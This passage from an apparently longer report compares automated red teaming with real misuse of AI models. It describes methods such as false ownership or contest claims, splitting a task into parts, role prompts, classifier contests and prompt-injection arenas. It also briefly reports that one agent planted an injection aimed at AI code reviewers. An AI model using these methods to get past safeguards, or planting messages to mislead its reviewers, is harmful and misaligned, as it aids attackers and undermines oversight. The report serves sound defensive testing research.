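Developers' reports describe similar methods. OpenAI (2025) found that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that most hacking-related activity involved requests that looked innocent by themselves. When the models refused to write malicious programs for the Russian-language operator, the operator asked for building blocks instead. The misuser in Google's report asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised computer. Gemini refused at first, but answered after the user claimed to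 be in a capture-the-flag contest. Google has also seen people tell Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert.

In Google's example, the model refuses a plain request but complies when the user adds a lie to it. This helps reconcile OpenAI's finding that models refuse with Talos's finding that they comply.

Some misuse doesn't require lying to the model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in a covert influence campaign that had ChatGPT write code for managing social media accounts, reformat lists of names and polish work reports. Earlier that year, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the same person had also asked it to edit status reports about other secret operations, and almost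 everyone who asks for help editing a report has a harmless purpose.

The table compares these methods with the ones that automated attackers use.

| Method | Seen in misuse | Closest match in automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of permission, ownership or a contest | Common in the logs from Talos; also reported by Google | GPT-Red posing as an administrator to Vendy |
| Job split into harmless-looking parts | Talos and OpenAI | Conversations that escalate gradually, though usually within one session |
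| Expert role | Google | PAIR's role-play instructions |
| Ordinary requests with a harmful purpose | OpenAI | Few, since no single answer breaks a rule |
| Scrambled or encoded text | No sophisticated examples in the part of the evidence that Talos describes | Best-of-N and suffix search |

Case studies like these show which methods people use but not what share of misuse each accounts for. The sample is also skewed, because the cases come only from people whom developers caught or who left their logs where Talos could find them. A careful attacker with an elaborate jailbreak may not appear in either group. Talos's evidence is still a useful check because it doesn't depend on a developer's filters detecting the activity.

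Automated attacks resemble real misuse most closely when they use false claims of authority. An automated attacker can easily discover that a model believes people who say they own a network, and testers would do well to include such claims even though they look too simple. The gap is bigger for harmful jobs split across several conversations. Most automated attackers are rewarded when a single answer or conversation is judged harmful, so they gain nothing by collecting harmless pieces from separate conversations and assembling them elsewhere.

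*Script Kiddie Uplift* tested models on eight hacking tasks that a beginner might try. Its researchers broke each task into innocent-looking steps, which experts checked for feasibility. Ten models from four families, using technology from mid-2025, rarely refused the steps. People designed these steps, but an automated attacker could write them too if its reward depended on the finished result.

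The misuse reports contain less evidence about prompt injection, the main subject of GPT-Red's training. They mostly concern people who misuse their own accounts, whereas an indirect injection targets somebody else's agent. Google (2026) reported in February that it hadn't seen advanced government-backed hacking groups attack leading models or AI products directly. Such attacks may be rare or hard to spot, or agents with access to anything valuable may still have been too new. In the British test, however, the Mythos 5 agent planted an injection in its code, aimed at any AI assistant that might review it.

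### What people used Claude for

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic provide the largest set of figures on misuse. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each had done to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The study shows what these people wanted but contains little information about how they worded their requests.

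Sixty-nine per cent of the accounts sought help developing tools, mostly malware. About 84 per cent sought help avoiding detection by the victim's security software, as opposed to Claude's safeguards. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. These accounts had higher risk scores than average.

Four fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Most automated jailbreak tests instead check whether a model will write forbidden text when asked. GPT-Red does attack coding agents, but mainly to trick them into harming their users. In the Claude Code misuse, the user is the attacker and the agent does what the user wants.

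Anthropic's most serious case involved a state-sponsored Chinese group that it calls GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools and let it carry out much of an espionage campaign on its own. The group used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. It stood out because its system let Claude choose and carry out one step after another, and the catalogue has no entry for such a system. Gaikwad's problem of missing categories therefore occurs even in a field with unusually thorough lists.

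Guru and colleagues selected accounts for which they had enough detail, so the percentages don't describe all misuse of Claude. The share of accounts that were medium-risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may partly explain this.

### Whether a successful attack is any help

An attacker who gets an answer may not get a good one. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks could make models less capable. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured the loss more precisely in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to check the quality of instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals. They defined the tax as

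$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

All the jailbreaks tested got models to answer mathematics questions they had been trained or told to refuse, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent. After a drop that large, a model that normally solves 90 problems out of 100 would solve about seven. Some of the jailbreaks reduced accuracy far less.

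A tester who measures how often a jailbreak works, but not whether the resulting answers are correct, can misjudge which attack is most dangerous. Suppose one jailbreak works on 80 per cent of requests and 50 per cent of the resulting answers are correct, while another works on 50 per cent of requests and 90 per cent of the answers are correct. The second has a lower success rate but produces correct answers to more requests (45 per cent against 40).

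The jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's accuracy after a jailbreak, probably matters less for the methods in Talos's logs. A sentence claiming permission doesn't distract a model from the problem the way a long role-play or a request in an obscure language can. Coding agents can also run their programs and correct errors. Neither point comes from Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, and both would be worth testing.

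Even a correct answer helps some people more than others. Talos concluded that what people achieved depended largely on their existing skill. Beginners produced malicious tools that worked to some extent but couldn't improve them, while experts built very effective ones. The person behind the email project knew a lot about bulk mail but little about programming, and much of the logged work was the model fixing faults it had introduced.

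Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between skill and risk. Their measure of technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of an account's risk score, which would account for about 8 per cent of the variation. This conflicts less with Talos's finding than it appears to, because the risk score combines signs of intent, the kind of help requested and the possible damage. A beginner who asks for dangerous things can therefore score highly without achieving any of them. Talos looked at what people had built, though in a handful of detailed cases instead of hundreds.

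Experiments with people can separate the model's contribution from the user's. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that neither beginners nor fairly technical people could solve some hacking challenges with the help of 2025 chatbots. Publicly available coding agents have since put such challenges within reach of anyone who can install one. RAND adds that defenders benefit from the same tools, which a test of attacks alone does not measure. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues more generally against treating such test results as measures of danger.

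Misuse reports have changed along with the models. In October 2025, OpenAI saw people adding AI to familiar methods to work faster, but found no evidence that its models had given them new attack capabilities. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a move from early experiments to industrial-scale use. Google has also identified an attack program that it believes someone developed with AI to exploit a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Older findings that jailbreaks offer little practical help may therefore be out of date.

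### Scoring the help a model gives

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI tries to measure how much a model's reply helps a user cause harm. Graders first score the user's request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the request look worse in hindsight. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who has only an explanation still has to write a program and find a target, while one who has a working program only has to find the target.

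The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders also judge the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a tool count as the complete tool. This covers a task split up within one conversation, but not one spread across several accounts.

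False claims of ownership are harder to handle. Oathout and colleagues tell graders to ignore cover stories and score what the request asks for, but an attacker and the network's owner can both ask for the same scan of "my network". Refusing everyone would also do harm, because most people who ask for security help are developers, students or defenders. Scale AI counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Anthropic checks who the user is, and sends some requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a program for verified defenders.

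In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of hacking ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each reply was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, which anyone can download, gave such replies to 44 per cent of the prompts. Every leading closed model did so for less than 16 per cent, and the best two for less than 1 per cent.

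These are single messages from a fixed set, so they share the weaknesses of other static benchmarks, and a rate below 1 per cent doesn't show that a persistent attacker would fail. The comparison is more useful because it implies that an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. One person in Talos's logs did this, moving to an uncensored model that completed the task. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes people who use different models at different stages. Jailbreaking a closed model therefore helps a wrongdoer only to the extent that it provides better help than an open model would have given freely.

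Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models the way attackers use them, as coding agents that write and run programs, and having security experts judge whether the resulting tool is dangerous. Scale AI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Anthropic's figure for Claude Code supports that conclusion. The method also avoids some of the difficulty of judging responses, because it is easier to establish whether a program breaks into a test computer than whether a paragraph about breaking in would be helpful.

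### Tracing a test result to a later incident

The best evidence that red teaming predicts misuse would be a record of weaknesses that testers found before a release and attackers exploited after it. Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts doesn't compare misuse with earlier test results. Real misuse has at least informed defences. Google used what it learned from the false contest claims to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini itself.

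Such a study would need a dated list of all the testers' findings, with the exact inputs, the model's settings, the number of attempts and whether the developer fixed the problem before release. It would also need the full conversations from later incidents, with the model version and safeguards in use at the time. People who don't know which findings the testers considered serious would then have to decide which incidents match which findings.

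The study would have to include failures as well as successes. If testers found that the homework tutor accepts any user's claim to be a teacher, and 200 banned pupils had made that claim, the developer would still need to know how many pupils tried it and failed, and how many real teachers made the same claim. A sample of ordinary conversations could supply those figures, with users' privacy protected.

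If the developer fixes the tutor before release and no incident follows, the finding looks like a false alarm even though the fix may have prevented harm. Researchers could compare weaknesses that developers fixed early with similar ones that they fixed late or left alone. Because developers tend to fix the worst problems first, the comparison would have to account for how serious each weakness looked at the time.

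The hardest information to get is what happened after the conversation ended. In one of its case studies, OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the people involved had carried out their plans or, if they had, which model they had used. Developers have the prompts, while victims and the security firms they hire have the evidence of damage, so someone would have to combine the two. The organisers of Dziemian and colleagues' contest set a small precedent by sharing their complete data with the British and American governments' AI institutes.

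## How people and models share the work

OpenAI and Anthropic use both people and automated attackers to test their products. People usually decide what to test and find the first examples. Models then generate many variants of these examples, people check some of the results, and the confirmed failures become tests or training data. Each handover can lose information, so the final test may be narrower than the original problem.

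### Choosing what to test

In the OpenAI programme that Ahmad and colleagues describe, staff pick the first areas to test because they have seen the model's early results. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The priorities included natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misleading and biased images for DALL-E 3.

OpenAI also has to decide which version the testers get. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what it can do, but some findings will be out of date once OpenAI adds the safeguards. Testing the released product shows exactly what users face, but users are already exposed to any problems the testers find.

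Testers record the conversation, the type of problem, a risk rating and notes on how they chose it. Ahmad and colleagues' list of common fields doesn't include how many attempts didn't produce the problem. Without that number, nobody can later tell whether the problem occurs every time or once in 500 tries.

### Turning a few examples into many

For DALL-E 3, outside testers found gaps in the defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds, and GPT-4 wrote many more like them. DALL-E 3 relies on a language model to write its image requests, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it enough to be acceptable. OpenAI could repeat this test easily, but it covered only text, while the human testers had judged the images themselves, so a harmful image generated from an innocent-looking request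 would pass.

Clarke (2026), in *Beyond manual red teaming*, describes the Automated Red-teaming Emulation System (ARES), which keeps the expert closer to the generated material. His employer, the British company Faculty, built ARES with the biosecurity group SecureBio. An expert names a topic, and one model writes opening questions. A second model plays the attacker in a conversation with the target, and a third scores the conversation for qualities such as accuracy and detail. ARES uses the highest-scoring conversations to guide the next batch of questions. The expert can also take over any conversation partway through.

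Seven biologists tried ARES and an ordinary chat window on two open models. With ARES they produced hundreds of conversations, compared with a median of five per session by hand, although some manual conversations ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the differences were statistically significant. One would also expect higher scores from volume alone, since the worst of 300 conversations will usually be worse than the worst of five. The biologists still preferred working by hand for creative or very specific lines of questioning, and they had mixed confidence in the automatic scores.

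Clarke concludes that the shortage shifts from conversations to people who can analyse them. He says experts sometimes have as little as ten hours for a whole field. Reading 300 conversations at three minutes each would take 15 hours, so some go unread, and which ones depends on the automatic scores. Clarke is describing his own company's product, and he doesn't report how many distinct, serious problems the biologists found per hour with each method. Faculty also hasn't established whether ARES works on models with strong safeguards.

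### Generated attacks followed by a human contest

Anthropic has published the fullest record of a programme that combines human and automated red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. The filters are based on a "constitution", a written list of allowed subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers on these subjects, and other programs translated, reworded and disguised them. An automated attacker also wrote new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. All of this became training data for the filters.

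Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Over an estimated 4,720 hours they submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype was too strict to release because it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

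The contest also revealed faults outside the filters. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let text through after a filter had flagged it. The most successful reports mostly exploited the automatic grader, either by rewording a dangerous question as a harmless one or by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Anthropic learned this by reading the reports and would have missed it if it had only counted successes.

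Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. They tested it with generated attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions. The attacks succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent without the filters, and no single way of disguising the questions worked on all ten. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demo on the same subject. According to its announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

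This is good evidence that people can find what a generated test misses, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the demo used exactly the same filters as the automated test. The participants could also see after each attempt whether an automatic grader had accepted the answer, which a real attacker could not.

### What the next round of testing found

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing of Anthropic's first filter design found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or they could have the model answer in code words. A filter that checks only the answer can't detect that "food flavoring" stands for a chemical, so the new filters check the answer together with the question.

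The researchers ran a contest for human attackers on each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
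| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The apparent improvement in the last row rests on very small counts. If the final version were only as good as the first, 198,000 queries would reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. If it were only as good as the two-stage version, they would reveal one or none nearly half the time. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half the questions between contests. Human testing at this scale can find a serious flaw, but it is too imprecise to rank two strong defences reliably.

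Some of the contest's testers were probably using scripts, since they sent 198,000 attempts at the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. This suggests that the attacker to worry about is a skilled person with good software, and that tests using only people or only software will underestimate what such an attacker can do.

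### Keeping what the testers found

Developers can use a confirmed attack as training material or as a regression test, which they rerun after every update to check that an old fault hasn't returned. They can't safely use it for both, because a model may learn that attack and remain open to similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues built a test set of about 7,000 human exchanges, using only testers whose work had never gone into training. Separating training and test data by tester is better than separating them by message, because one tester's messages often resemble each other.

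A test made from every prompt the testers tried would also be poor, because even a model with no safety training would pass most of it. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the contest prompts on such a model, only about 16 per cent counted as successful attacks, probably because testers had changed the questions' meaning to get past the filters.

Gray Swan filters more heavily. Its spring 2025 contest on AI agents produced 62,000 successful attacks, and The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that the results became a benchmark with a curated set of 4,700 attacks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company also uses contest data to train Shade, an automated attacker it sells to businesses.

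Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and that participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy keeps dangerous methods away from criminals, but another developer whose model has the same weakness may not hear about it.

### The people who do the testing

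Gray Swan relaunched its public arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections and new scenarios every week. The rules require a person to direct each agent, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the tester has to set up web pages, files or forum posts for the agent to read. The new arena therefore includes beginners' challenges and training certificates.

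Most human testers earn modest pay. Forbes describes a security engineer who entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. He started because he enjoyed watching models fail.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, worry about how automation will affect human red teamers. They draw on their earlier research with content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social networks. Companies automated much of that work to save money and spare workers distress. But moderators then had to keep up with a faster flow of material, often without more support, and wrongly flagged posts could add to their workload. An inaccurate automated judge could similarly overload red teamers by sending them thousands of attacks wrongly marked as successful.

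They would rather automate particular tasks. A program could write variations on an expert's prompt, flag obvious violations and leave doubtful cases to people. It could also introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually, or turn realistic images into drawings, though a drawing may lose the upsetting detail that the tester has to judge.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that expertise grows with practice. Moderators who dealt with terrorism for a long time learned to recognise it in context. Red teamers who only approve or reject a model's verdicts may never develop that knowledge. This argument by analogy is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether red teamers' skills decline when they use automated tools.

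There is little direct evidence about what testers want. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, wanted tools that adapt to each setting and thought that experts from many fields would have to supply the first examples and principles. An automated tool has nothing to start from in a field with no data or earlier tests.

### What a finding costs

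Published costs are mostly prize money, and they vary by a factor of thousands because the contests counted different things.

| Contest | Prizes paid | Outcome | Prize money per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, agents, spring 2025 | $171,800 | 62,000 successful attacks | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, indirect injections, late 2025 | $40,000 | 8,648 successful attacks | $4.60 |
| Anthropic, prototype filters | $95,000 | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak | $840 per report |
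| Anthropic, public demo | $55,000 | 4 people answered all eight questions | $13,750 |

The prize and success totals for the spring contest come from Gray Swan (2025). Some of the prize money was for other things, such as finding harmless requests that a model refused. The Anthropic prototype total includes almost $3,000 for answering surveys.

All these figures leave out staff, computing and unpaid time. Anthropic paid an average of about $15 for each hour participants spent on its demo, but four winners received all the money and the other 335 participants were unpaid. Hiring testers at $50 an hour would have cost $185,000 for the same number of hours.

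Automation can be much cheaper per successful attack. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run of random spelling changes that got GPT-4o to comply with about 80 harmful requests, or roughly 11 cents each. But GPT-4o is an older model, and the figure excludes the cost of checking the answers by hand. OpenAI hasn't published costs for its external programme, which Ahmad and colleagues call resource-intensive, and Clarke gives none for ARES. The most useful figure would be the cost of finding a new and serious kind of failure, but it isn't available for any of the three.

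### An example: an agent that reads customers' email

Suppose the publisher of the homework tutor also has an agent that answers customer email. It can look up orders, change delivery addresses and refund up to $50. An attacker can send it any email but can't change its instructions. The publisher might divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| List what the agent must never do | Support staff and a security engineer | They know which mistakes cost money or expose a customer |
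| Write 20 different attacks | People, with ideas from past contests | Variety matters most here, and a model may repeat itself |
| Write 50 variants of each | A model | The work is repetitive, and people would do it slowly |
| Detect wrong refunds and address changes | A short program | The order system records both |
| Detect misleading replies | A model, then a person | The verdict depends on meaning |
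| Rate how serious each failure is | People | The same leak may be trivial for one customer and dangerous for another |
| Rerun the tests after each update | A program | The comparison needs identical tests |
| Try anything for two days | People who haven't seen the list | They may notice a harm that it omits |

Past contests are a good source of attack ideas. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes one in which researchers developed injections against specific defences. The program should check the order system rather than the agent's reply, because an agent can carry out an attack without mentioning it, as many did in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied.

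Twenty attacks with 50 variants each make 1,000 emails. If the publisher sends each one five times, people would need about 250 hours to read all 5,000 results at three minutes each. If the automatic checks flag 150 results, staff could read those and a random 200 of the other 4,850 in under 18 hours. If the 200 contain no failures, the publisher can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the unflagged results are failures, which still allows for roughly 70.

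For each confirmed failure, the publisher should save the exact email, the agent's version and settings, everything the agent did, the number of tries and the reason for the severity rating. The publisher should also set aside perhaps five of the original 20 attacks, with all their variants, for testing only. If it set aside random emails instead, nearly every test email would have close variants in the training data.

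### Dividing the budget

The case for spending most of the money on automation is strong. A human campaign tests one version of a product, and the publisher may update its agent every week. People are slow at rerunning known attacks and writing variants, and they probably don't enjoy it. Some of the material is also distressing. Skilled testers are scarce, so paying them to write the fiftieth version of an injection wastes their skill. Much contest money already goes on repetition, judging by how few of Gray Swan's 62,000 successful attacks ended up in its benchmark.

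Automated attackers still depend on people for much of their material. Anthropic's attacker worked from descriptions of known techniques, and Gray Swan trains Shade on what contestants do. A developer that stopped paying people would save money at first, but its attacker's techniques would become outdated. Cunningham and colleagues warn from experience that relying only on generated tests can produce defences that fit those tests too closely, and they consider regular human red teaming essential.

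Anthropic's contests support paying human testers, but they are weaker evidence for open-ended testing because the company chose the questions in advance. The programming error was unexpected, but it turned up while people were pursuing a fixed goal. The best examples from open-ended testing are failures such as GPT-4o imitating users' voices, and OpenAI hasn't said how many hours of testing it takes to find such a failure.

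Prizes for new findings are one way to pay for such work. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in two open models. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) objected that it was unclear which flaws were already known or whether anyone had dealt with them. She also asked who decides which risks matter. If the developer's own list defines what is new and important, a contest can miss the same flaws the developer missed, which open-ended testing is supposed to find.

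Cost per finding is a bad way to set the budget for human testing, because a thousand variants of one fault count as a thousand findings and a new kind of failure counts as one. A developer could instead fix the number of hours people spend testing before each release and count the new entries they add to its list of harms. If they add none over several releases, the developer should try different testers before cutting the hours, since the same people may have run out of ideas.
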